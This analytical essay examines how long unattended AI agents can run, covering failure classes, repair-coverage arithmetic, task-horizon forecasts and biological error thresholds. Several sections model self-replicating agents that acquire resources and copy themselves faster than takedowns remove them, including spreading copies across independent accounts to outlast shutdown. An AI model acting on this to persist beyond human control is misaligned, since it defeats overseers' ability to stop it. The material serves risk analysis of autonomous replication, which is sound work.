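# Self-maintenance and repair of long-running AI agents without human upkeep

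## The parts of a long-running agent and the question of upkeep

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and keeps some memory of what it did. Many agents finish a task in minutes and stop. Others run for weeks or months. They start up on a schedule, read incoming messages, work on open tasks and leave notes for the next session. Such an agent is installed software as well as a model, and installed software tends to stop working without upkeep. Passwords expire, libraries change, and the company that supplies the model withdraws it and offers another.

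Upkeep is all the work that keeps an agent running, whoever or whatever does it. Self-maintenance is upkeep that the agent does without human help, and an agent's unattended lifetime is how long it keeps working after people stop looking after it. There is little direct evidence on that lifetime. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on how to build, test and maintain agent software, and found that controlled evaluations were common but evidence from sustained operation was more limited. Much of what anyone can say about months of unattended running therefore comes from older fields, or from people who kept an agent running and recorded what broke.

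### One agent, layer by layer

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adopts a common description of an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, calls tools and stores memory. It determines what the model sees, which actions it can take, what is kept from one step to the next and what happens after an error. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) add the environment in which the agent acts and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Both additions matter for upkeep because much of what breaks is in the environment, and much of the repair falls to whoever delegated the authority.

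OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps, is a convenient example. Its model does the reasoning but keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send it the agent's identity, instructions, relevant memories and recent conversation every time. The owner can pay to use a model on a company's machines through an API, or use open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. According to ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview*, switching providers requires changing one line of configuration. Someone still has to notice that a switch is needed, choose the replacement and pay the bill.

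The harness is a single long-running process, called the gateway, which routes messages, calls the model, runs commands and wakes the agent at intervals. Its owner installs updates, reads the logs when the agent stops responding, runs a repair tool and restarts the process. Updating a live agent is awkward because the new version can arrive when the agent is halfway through a job. Ge and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic ran old and new versions of a research agent side by side for this reason, and moved the traffic over gradually.

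Memory consists mostly of plain text files: one for the agent's persona, one for operating instructions, a dated log for each day and an optional file of long-term facts. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* advises owners to back up these files to a private online repository. Settings, logins and records of past sessions are in another directory and need a separate backup. Instruction files also have to be kept short. By default the harness cuts off any that run beyond 20,000 characters when it loads them, so if notes keep growing, the model will eventually not see all of them. The running conversation has a similar limit, so harnesses commonly use compaction, which replaces the long working history with a shorter summary that fits the model's input.

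The harness runs on an operating system and its libraries. These are dependencies, meaning outside software or services that a program needs to work. The owner applies security updates and decides which dependencies to pin, which means keeping them at an exact version. The operating system usually also provides a supervisor, a simple program that monitors other programs and restarts them when they fail.

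All of this needs a host. The prerequisites in freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* include "a machine that stays on", which can be a small rented server or an old desktop, as well as an account with a model provider and a phone with WhatsApp. The account and phone belong to the last layer, accounts and payment. A person signs up, proves their identity, supplies a card and logs in again when a session ends. Each account comes with a credential, meaning a password, key, token or certificate that proves the right to use a service. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around agents that keep themselves going, yet it reports that the researchers "created accounts, repaired failures" and made changes the agents asked for.

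### Five kinds of failure

Crashed processes are the simplest kind of failure. OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting* describes one on the Mac. Maintenance sleep can briefly switch off the Wi-Fi driver, and in releases before 2026.5.26, an outgoing connection made during that time could raise an error that ended the gateway process. The Mac's supervisor normally restarts the process, but after a burst of crashes it can stop doing so until somebody logs in or opens the agent's dashboard. The agent is then silent for minutes or hours and restarts just as its owner checks on it. Besides upgrading, the developers suggest a short script that checks every five minutes whether the process is running and starts it if it is not.

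Dependency drift is the growing mismatch between a program and the changing things it depends on. For example, OpenClaw's current repair tool no longer converts one state file from the layout used in releases before July. An owner who hasn't updated since June has to install version 2026.9.7 and convert the file there before moving to the newest release, or the file will stay unconverted. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of how developers fix bugs in agents, found that version and reference changes dominate the fixes for agents built on LangChain, a widely used library. Developers pin a library to a specific version, for instance, or correct an import statement after a module has moved.

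Platform and API changes are also drift, but I class them separately because pinning doesn't prevent them. An owner can pin a library stored on their own disk, but a platform runs on someone else's machines and changes when its operator decides. OpenClaw's manual describes model providers whose servers begin to answer only "Your request was blocked", often because of a security filter in front of them. A tiny handwritten test request may still get through while the agent's normal requests fail. Whoever runs the filter has to add a rule to fix this.

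Expired credentials are the most predictable class of problem because many services issue login tokens with an end date. OpenClaw's repair tool checks those dates and can refresh a token that is about to expire. Renewal can still fail for one agent if an old copy of the login stays attached to it after the owner logs in again. The provider then keeps rejecting that agent's requests until the tool deletes the copy.

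Corrupted memory is the fifth class. OpenClaw 2026.4.24 builds wrote duplicate branches into some session transcripts, and the repair tool now looks for and removes them. Such damage can be rare. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) reports 85 recorded failures in 78,933 invocations, or about one in 930, during one months-long deployment. The count can include only faults that the instruments can detect, and a well-formed but false note raises no error.

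These failures can occur at many points in even a small part of an agent. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied skills, the written procedures that agents keep and reuse for tasks such as deploying a web service. Their software listed the packages, addresses, settings and login methods mentioned in each skill. It typically found 15 to 40 of these items per skill, with a median of 22 for one of the models they used. Not every item is essential, since a version number can go out of date harmlessly in a comment but not in an installation command. Still, an agent with fifty skills has about a thousand references to external details that can change.

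The classes can be compared by failure rate, the expected number of breakdowns per unit of time, and repair coverage, the share of breakdowns that a system fixes without outside help. In self-maintenance, coverage depends heavily on what has broken. An agent whose email password has expired can notice the error, reason about it and try a fix. If the key to its model has expired or the gateway process is down, the agent cannot reason, and any repair has to come from a fallback model, a supervisor or a person.

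### A taxonomy from the office

In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) sort the failures differently. They focus on agents that office workers without software training build on low-code platforms. Their example is an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. After the agent had begun to handle sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly and who would get the alert, and no one could answer.

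Their taxonomy has nine classes, each with a routine check. The right-hand column gives the nearest of the five classes used here.

| Class in Levy and Berger | What the check examines | Nearest of the five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependency | Is the model still available, and does a change of model alter results? | Platform and API changes |
| Tool invocation | Do test calls return the expected fields? | Platform and API changes, or dependency drift |
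| Retrieval | Can the agent reach its sources, and do test queries find the right material? | Corrupted memory, in part |
| Permission and credential | Are tokens and access rights still active? | Expired credentials |
| Output contract | Does the output have the required form? | None; a symptom of several |
| Workflow and scheduling | Did the last scheduled run succeed? | Crashed processes, in part |
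| Semantic degradation | Do sample prompts still give acceptable answers? | None; a symptom of several |
| Ownership | Does the agent have a valid owner and someone to escalate to? | None |
| Governance | Does an inventory list the agent, with its history and rules for retiring it? | None |

The two lists agree on the technical core but differ beyond it. Levy and Berger have no class for a dead process or a broken library, presumably because the low-code platform's operator handles both. They do have classes for ownership and governance, which make sense inside a company but mostly don't apply to an agent that has no owner from the start. Their most useful addition is silent degradation, in which stale sources or reduced access can leave an agent producing output that looks normal but is no longer reliable. Measuring an agent's unattended lifetime by whether its process still runs would miss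 this failure.

Levy and Berger also built a prototype auditor, a language model with instructions, which reached the expected verdict in all six test scenarios. They wrote both the scenarios and the expected verdicts, so the result shows little more than that such an auditor is feasible. They concede that the auditor is vulnerable to the same drift, API changes and tool failures it should detect, and an agent that maintains itself has the same weakness.

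*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers another way to divide upkeep, based on whether change comes from the model, the interfaces and tools the agent operates, or the surrounding ecosystem. This scheme is better suited to planning maintenance than to diagnosing why an agent has stopped.

### Running, copying, earning and adapting

Keeping itself running is one of several things that an independent agent might do, and discussions often merge them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, separate them more carefully than most. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties: it operates without real-time oversight, acquires its own resources, persists by migrating or replicating, and adapts to change. Two of these come with a threshold. An agent pays its way when its expected revenue over some period covers its operating costs:

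$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

Here $R$ is the revenue and $C$ the total cost, which adds up what the agent spends on model calls, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. A line of copies persists when new copies appear faster than others shut them down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Breakdown appears in the first condition only as a cost, and the second has no separate term for copies that stop by themselves. Copying can substitute for repair as long as faults affect one machine at a time, because a healthy copy replaces the broken one. It does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables many copies at once because they share a dependency, such as a single account with a model provider.

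Adaptation is the property closest to maintenance. Qu and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which the agent observes its performance, proposes a change, tests and deploys it, and rolls it back if things get worse. Replacing a call to a withdrawn API is both adaptation and maintenance. But an agent that restarts its processes and renews its tokens every month is maintaining itself without adapting, and an agent can adapt its business strategy while failing to maintain itself, for example by letting its disk fill up.

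The debate on autonomous replication has mostly been about whether AI agents can copy themselves and earn money. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) set out the early definition at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new systems and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy fails and change it. The paper's twelve test tasks include setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a rented server. Only one tests whether the agent can keep itself running, by writing a script that starts it again after its machine restarts. Replication tests, which evaluate whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself, grew out of this concern. *The AI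 Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes "maintaining copies" in its definition, but only as half of one item in a list of four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses persistence to mean continuing to operate despite attempts at shutdown, through replication and self-defence. This emphasis is understandable in work on containment, which is concerned with agents that people try to stop and cannot, rather than agents that stop because nobody renewed a certificate.

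### The claim and its rivals

The claim examined here is that maintenance is the main bottleneck for an unsupervised agent. If so, an agent with money and a working method of copying itself would still stop before long because something broke that neither the agent nor its automation repaired. Better earning or faster copying would then add little to how long it runs unattended. Qu and colleagues make a similar claim when they call reliability over long horizons "a central technical bottleneck", although they mean small errors that build up over the steps of a task more than expired tokens and moved libraries.

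One rival view is that maintenance is ordinary coding work spread over a long time, and that agents will become able to do it as their general ability improves. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) points out that coding agents are already a plausible way to repair programs that an update has broken.

Another objection is that simple automation already handles most of the upkeep without any intelligence. Automatic dependency updates are routine, and OpenClaw's *Doctor*, a scripted repair tool, checks for problems such as outdated settings, expiring logins, damaged transcripts and misconfigured supervisors.

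The binding limit may also be access. Companies and institutions grant it and can withdraw it, and an agent cannot restore it by being good at repair. Masumori and colleagues met sign-up barriers, phone verification and CAPTCHAs that assume a human user. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably complete.

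## How long an unrepaired system lasts: the arithmetic of failure and repair

Suppose an agent depends on ten things, such as a login, a library and a payment card, and stops as soon as any one of them breaks. The simplest model gives each part a constant failure rate, so a part that has worked for a year is exactly as likely to break tomorrow as a new one. It also treats the parts as independent. Part $i$, with failure rate $\lambda_i$, still works after $t$ days with probability $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, and the agent still runs only if every part does:

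$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda_1 t} \times \dots \times e^{-\lambda_n t} = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n$$

Failure rates therefore add up, and without repairs the mean unattended lifetime is $1/\lambda$. If each of the ten parts breaks about once in 300 days, something breaks about every 30 days. The mean lifetime is then 30 days. Half of all such agents stop within 21 days, and about 5% last for 90. (The 300 days is a round number for illustration, not a measured rate of software breakage.)

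Now suppose that a script, or the agent itself, fixes a share $c$ of breakdowns (the repair coverage) quickly and completely. Only the other breakdowns stop the agent, and they arrive at the rate $\lambda(1-c)$, so the mean lifetime becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(1-c)}$$

| Repair coverage | Mean lifetime | Chance of lasting 90 days | Mean lifetime if a credential expires on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
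| 0% | 30 days | 5% | 29 days |
| 50% | 60 days | 22% | 47 days |
| 90% | 300 days | 74% | 78 days |
| 99% | 3,000 days | 97% | 89 days |

Most of the benefit comes at high coverage. Raising coverage from 0% to 50% adds a month, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds more than seven years.

Coverage usually differs between parts, so the rate of unrepaired breakdowns is the sum of $\lambda_i(1-c_i)$ over all parts. If nine parts are always repaired and the tenth never is, the mean time to an unrepaired breakdown is 300 days, the same as with 90% coverage of every part, and further work on the nine cannot raise it. For an agent that repairs itself, the key to its own model is a part like the tenth.

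### Expiry dates and bad repairs

Some parts stop on a fixed date. If a credential expires after $D$ days and nothing renews it, the agent cannot last longer than $D$, however low $\lambda$ is. Its mean lifetime is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(1-c)D}}{\lambda(1-c)}$$

which gives the last column of the table. An agent that would have broken within a month anyway hardly notices the cap. An agent with 99% coverage loses nearly all of its advantage. Automatic renewal removes the cap, but then every renewal has to work. Ten credentials on 90-day terms need forty renewals a year, and if each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all forty do is only 67%.

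Repairs can also cause faults. When the new fault is visible, it is just one more breakdown for the repair system to handle. Let each repair cause a visible fault with probability $p$, and let $q$ be the chance that a breakdown eventually leads to one that nothing fixes. Then $q = (1-c) + cpq$, so

$$q = \frac{1-c}{1-cp}$$

With 90% coverage and a new fault in one repair out of ten, the mean lifetime falls only from 300 to 273 days.

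Hidden faults are much worse. Suppose 5% of repairs look successful but leave a fault that the repair system cannot detect and that soon stops the agent. At 99% coverage, the mean lifetime drops from 3,000 days to about 500. Perfect coverage would raise it only to 600, so checking repairs is then more useful than attempting more of them.

### Copies instead of repairs

An agent that can copy itself might not need repair at all. Take $n$ independent copies that nobody replaces. While $k$ of them are running, the next failure comes after $1/(k\lambda)$ days on average. Adding up these waits gives the mean time until the last copy fails:

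$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Lifetime grows very slowly as copies are added. Ten copies last 2.9 times as long as one, and 1,000 copies last about 7.5 times as long. In the running example, 1,000 unrepaired copies last 225 days, which is less than a single copy lasts with 90% repair coverage. Matching that single copy would take more than 12,000 unrepaired copies.

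The result changes if each running copy produces new ones at rate $b$. The population dies out if $b$ is below the failure rate $\lambda$ and tends to grow if $b$ is above it, although a run of early failures can still wipe it out. In that case, the chance of dying out when starting from $m$ copies is $(\lambda/b)^m$, so the risk from random faults becomes negligible when there are many copies. If each copy produces another every 20 days on average and fails after an average of 30, the chance is 67% starting from one copy and under 2% starting from ten.

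Qu and colleagues' condition for a lasting line of copies should count breakdowns along with takedowns, so agents must copy themselves faster than the two together remove copies. Copying also gains no time if the new copy inherits its parent's outdated library or a login with the same expiry date.

Both calculations assume that copies fail independently, so neither holds if a common-cause failure can disable every copy at once. If such failures occur at rate $\gamma$, the population's mean lifetime cannot exceed $1/\gamma$, whatever $n$ and $b$ are. A thousand copies that share one account with a model provider, and lose it about once in 300 days, last at most 300 days on average. Spreading them over five independent accounts raises that limit to 685 days, by the formula above with accounts in place of copies. To do better, the agents would need to open new accounts faster than they lose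 old ones.

A backup can be much less useful if even a small share of failures has a common cause. Suppose an agent has two model providers, and each connection fails about every 300 days and takes a day to restore. If the failures are independent, the mean time until both are down is about 45,000 days, or more than 120 years. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as an expired payment card on both accounts, the mean falls to less than eight years.

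### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Real systems can wear out, or become safer after early problems. The Weibull distribution allows for either with one extra parameter, the shape $\kappa$. If $T_{50}$ is the time by which half the systems have failed, then

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 1 means the failure rate is constant, a lower value means it falls with time, and a higher value means it rises. The value of $\kappa$ matters most far from the median. Among agents with a median lifetime of 21 days, 19% last 90 days if $\kappa$ is 0.6, 5% if it is 1, and 0.2% if it is 1.5.

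There is little data on how long agents run before something breaks. The debate has mostly used a related curve, which shows how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR measures task length by the time a human expert needs, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

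Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, equal to its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would follow if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one ruined the whole. The model predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the noise. The model fit humans less well. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

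Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A new Weibull fit to METR's data had put the shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The shape was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and newer models had longer horizons but much the same shape. Compared with the half-life model, the Weibull fit gives better odds on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse odds on shorter ones. Success rates at the extremes remain uncertain, because METR's own curve fits about as well but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long.

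### Forecasts for month-long plans

A forum analysis from the same month used the Weibull curve to forecast when agents could carry out much longer plans. It started from a 50% horizon of 5 hours, doubled it every seven months, fixed $\kappa$ at 0.7 and counted a month as 160 working hours. On those assumptions, a month-long plan has a 10% chance of success around July 2027, 25% around March 2028 and 50% in January 2029. The author expected $\kappa$ to stay constant as models get larger, because current models reread a growing history at every step and do not learn on the job as people do.

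The horizon has since grown much faster than that. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, agents reached it a year ahead of the forum forecast. The same formula then gives a month-long plan a 16% chance of success today. Two more doublings would raise that chance to 50% by about the end of June 2027, a year and a half ahead of the forecast.

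These dates depend on the accuracy of the time horizons used to calculate them. METR had called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks. The new set has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times barely changes the doubling times. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put today's chance of completing a month-long plan anywhere from 4% to 36%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) mildly supports extrapolating to longer tasks. A task's difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

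I think the larger doubt is how well these tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which Faisal gives as about 16 and 9 minutes. With an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a $\kappa$ of 0.7, a month-long plan would practically never succeed.

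A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a $\kappa$ below 1 even when the failure rate within each task is constant, so the curve alone can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after surviving a while. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated tasks that each had a constant failure rate, which gave a fitted $\kappa$ of 0.53. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

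A falling failure rate can also be misleading for unattended agents. Suppose half of all installations are fragile, with a mean lifetime of 15 days, and half are sturdy, with a mean of 150. After 60 days, 97% of the survivors are sturdy, so the average failure rate has fallen by more than a factor of four, although no single installation has become safer.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate declines within a task, and some evidence that it rises for several of the strongest models. But this analysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, and it did not hold. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task went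 on to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So $\kappa$ is a usable summary of how success varies across tasks, but it is weak evidence about how one agent's failure rate changes over time, and even weaker evidence that the cause lies in how models are built.

### From task horizons to repair coverage

Much of upkeep consists of short, separate jobs, such as renewing logins or correcting import statements, rather than a month-long plan. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the time horizon affects an agent's lifetime mainly through repair coverage, the chance of getting each small job right.

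Suppose a typical repair would take a person an hour. An agent with a 40-hour horizon completes it 98% of the time if $\kappa$ is 1 and 95% of the time if $\kappa$ is 0.7. With a breakdown every 30 days, the mean lifetimes are about 1,750 and 590 days, respectively. A low $\kappa$ improves the odds on very long plans but worsens them on short jobs, so it makes upkeep less reliable. With the 16-minute figure from inside OpenAI, coverage ($c$) is only 57% and the agent lasts about 70 days. These estimates range from ten weeks to almost five years, almost entirely because $c$ is uncertain.

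Retrying helps less than expected because an agent fails at some tasks every time. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If repairs follow that pattern, the agent would fix about half of all faults at the first attempt and two thirds with unlimited retries, but it would never fix the remaining third.

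General progress may not raise coverage as quickly as horizons suggest, either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. One of their measures comes close to repair coverage for brief faults. They deliberately cause tool timeouts and error responses, then divide the agent's success rate under those conditions by its normal rate. But an agent can score well by retrying or switching tools, whereas an expired login has to be repaired.

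### When maintenance is the binding limit

An agent can stop because of a fault that nothing repairs, because it runs out of money or because someone shuts it down. Treat these as random events with rates $u$, $m$ and $s$, where $u$ is the sum of $\lambda_i(1-c_i)$ from before. The mean lifetime is

$$L = \frac{1}{u + m + s}$$

Maintenance limits a single agent's lifetime more than money and shutdown combined when $u > m + s$. Eliminating all unrepaired faults would then more than double the agent's lifetime, while giving it both unlimited money and complete safety from shutdown would less than double it.

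For example, suppose an agent runs out of money about once in 100 days, is shut down about once in 1,000, and breaks down about once in 30. Without repairs, it lasts 23 days on average. Unlimited money would extend that to 29 days, and perfect repair would extend it to 91. If the agent repairs 90% of breakdowns, it lasts 70 days on average, and running out of money becomes the most likely cause of failure. Unlimited money would then extend its life to 231 days, compared with 91 for perfect repair.

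If the agent can copy itself, the copying rate $b$ matters too. While $b$ is below $u + m + s$, copies disappear faster than they appear, and either faster copying or better repair would help. Above that threshold, the loss of single copies hardly matters, and the population ends only when something stops all of it. Let $\gamma$ now be the rate of common-cause failures that nothing repairs, and let $M$ and $S$ be the rates at which the whole population runs out of money or someone shuts all of it down. Maintenance, rather than money or copying, is then the binding limit when

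$$b > u + m + s \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma > M + S$$

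## Error accumulation and repair in living things as a model for copied agents

A line of copied agents can deteriorate even when new copies appear faster than breakdowns and takedowns remove them, because each copy may contain small mistakes and pass them on. Genomes have the same problem. Biologists have calculated how accurate copying must be to preserve a genome, and have measured how accurate it is in living cells.

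### Eigen's error threshold

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, asked how much information a population of self-copying molecules can preserve. Each molecule is a chain of $L$ symbols, such as the letters of RNA. If copying gets each symbol right with probability $q$, independently of the others, a whole copy is perfect with probability $q^L$.

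The simplest derivation lumps all damaged chains together. An intact chain makes $\sigma$ copies in the time a damaged one makes one, and no later error ever restores the original. If the population keeps a constant size and a share $x$ of it is intact, the intact share in the next round is

$$x' = \frac{\sigma q^L x}{\sigma x + 1 - x}$$

The numerator counts perfect copies of intact chains, and the denominator counts all copies. While intact chains are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so each round multiplies their share by $\sigma q^L$. The intact version therefore persists only if $\sigma q^L > 1$. Taking logarithms, and using $-\ln q \approx 1-q$ for rare errors, gives the error threshold:

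$$L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{1-q}$$

The average number of errors per copy, $L(1-q)$, must therefore stay below $\ln \sigma$. With $\sigma = 2$, the limit is 0.69 errors, so more than half of all copies must be perfect. A larger advantage raises the limit only slowly, to 2.3 errors at $\sigma = 10$ and 6.9 at $\sigma = 1{,}000$. Below the threshold, the intact share settles at $(\sigma q^L - 1)/(\sigma - 1)$. Above it, the original disappears and the population drifts from one variant to another, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

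The threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life. According to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, an error rate of 1%, already optimistic for early molecules, limits a chain to about 100 symbols. More accurate copying requires enzymes, but the instructions for an enzyme require a longer chain. *Hypercycle* describes this circular dependency as Eigen's paradox. An agent does not face this problem because the operating system provides accurate copying from the start.

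### The threshold for 50 KB of text

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay about agents that spread by copying themselves, estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 KB, or roughly 50,000 characters. If intact agents copy themselves twice as fast as damaged ones, the tolerable error rate is $\ln 2 / 50{,}000$, or about 1.4 characters in 100,000.

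| Wrong characters | Average errors per copy | Perfect copies | Intact share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 21% |
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.7 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0% |

Ordinary file copying is far more accurate than any process listed in the table. A program can also compute a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, for the original and the copy, and copy the file again if the checksums differ. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in four billion, and a 256-bit checksum misses practically none.

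A model that rewrites its own notes, as in compaction, changes far more. Altering one 70-character sentence gives an error rate of 140 characters in 100,000, a hundred times the tolerable rate. But those 70 changes arrive together in one copy, whereas the formula assumes that errors are scattered independently. Wang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking viral evolution*, raise the same issue for viruses, where some genome copies may collect many more errors than others. The average error rate is then a poor guide. An agent that copies its files exactly nine times out of ten and garbles them completely the tenth time has a very high average error rate, but with $\sigma = 2$ the intact version still keeps an 80% share. For agents, it is more useful to measure how often a rewrite damages something important.

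Staying below the threshold also does not protect a single agent that keeps rewriting its notes, because there is no better copy to replace a damaged one. At the highest error rate the threshold allows for $\sigma = 2$, each rewrite has a 50% chance of being error-free, so the chance of ten error-free rewrites in a row is about one in a thousand. For a 90% chance of intact notes after 100 rewrites, the agent would need an error rate of about 2 characters in 100 million, more than 600 times lower than Eigen's limit.

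### Proofreading and repair

Cells correct DNA copying errors in several stages, which *Escherichia coli DNA replication* describes for a common gut bacterium. The copying enzyme first selects letters that fit its active site. A wrong letter makes the end of the new strand unstable, so the end tends to slip into a second site, which cuts the letter off in a step called proofreading. Later, in mismatch repair, proteins scan the new DNA for distortions and remove a stretch of up to about 1,000 letters around the error. The copying enzyme then fills the gap.

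Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025), in *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators*, cite an error rate of about one in a million letters for *E. coli* without proofreading or mismatch repair, or about five errors per copy of the genome. With both mechanisms, bacteria typically acquire as little as one mutation per genome in a thousand generations. By Eigen's formula, if every error mattered, an intact genome would have to reproduce almost 150 times as fast as a damaged one to persist at five errors per copy, but only 0.1% faster at one error per thousand copies.

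Human cells copy DNA even more accurately. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a Model System for Eukaryotic Cell Biology* gives an error rate of one in 10,000 to 100,000 letters before correction and about one in 10 billion per cell division after it, so correction misses at most one error in 100,000. These rates are not a physical limit. *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life* reports that mutation rates vary about a thousandfold between species, and argues that natural selection stops improving accuracy once the remaining benefit is too small to outweigh chance.

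Mismatch repair depends on identifying which of two mismatched letters is the original. In *E. coli*, the old strand has chemical marks that the new one temporarily lacks, and the repair proteins cut the unmarked strand. An agent with two conflicting notes needs a similar mark. Dates help, but the older note may be either the correct original or out of date.

Repair can also become overloaded. Tanneur and colleagues disabled proofreading, mismatch repair or both in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and counted the mutations that accumulated. Their analysis suggests that without proofreading, so many errors reach mismatch repair that it misses a larger share of them. The lifetime formulas for agents use a fixed repair coverage, but coverage could similarly fall when many things break at once. Repair systems can themselves be damaged. Natural strains with unusually high mutation rates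 have often lost mismatch repair, much as an agent summarising its notes might lose the instruction to check its backups.

### Muller's ratchet

A small population can lose its intact version even below the error threshold. With $\sigma = 2$ and 0.65 errors per copy, the formula gives an intact share of 4%. A group of 20 copies then contains less than one intact copy on average, and chance soon eliminates the intact version. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), which applies Eigen's theory to evolving programs, notes that the threshold is still useful for finite populations, because the expected time until the original is lost rises by several orders of magnitude once the mutation rate drops below it.

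Without some way to restore the original, the loss is permanent. The best remaining copies have one harmful error, and chance eventually removes those too. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. It affects populations that reproduce without sex, since their offspring cannot have fewer harmful mutations than their ancestors did. If the damage builds up until the population dies out, biologists call it mutational meltdown. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* describes an experiment in which *Salmonella* lineages that could not take up genes from other bacteria accumulated harmful mutations, and some lost the ability to make amino acids they needed.

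Sex counters the ratchet by combining undamaged parts of two genomes. Gene conversion, in which a cell overwrites part of one chromosome with the matching part of its partner, may be a partial substitute. In simulations by Kopčak and Hartfield (2026, *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed*), it exposed harmful mutations to selection and helped remove them, but widespread removal seemed to need higher rates than biologists have measured. Some animals, such as bdelloid rotifers, seem to have survived for very long periods with little or no sex, and it is still unclear how.

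An agent can turn the ratchet back by restoring a backup, or by merging good files from several copies. Eigen's equations do contain a term for damaged copies that turn back into the original. He called it a "repair of errors" and left it out because it is usually negligible in molecules, where only a lucky mutation can undo an earlier one. With backups, it can be the most important term. Let each copy be perfect with probability $Q$, give intact agents no reproductive advantage at all, and let a check after each round restore a share $r$ of the damaged copies. The intact share then settles at

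$$\frac{r}{1 - Q(1-r)}$$

If only half of all copies are perfect, restoring 10% of the damaged ones from backup each round keeps 18% intact in the long run, and restoring 90% keeps 95% intact. There is no error threshold beyond which all intact copies are lost, and the copies don't need to compete. The result depends on detecting the damage and having a backup that predates it.

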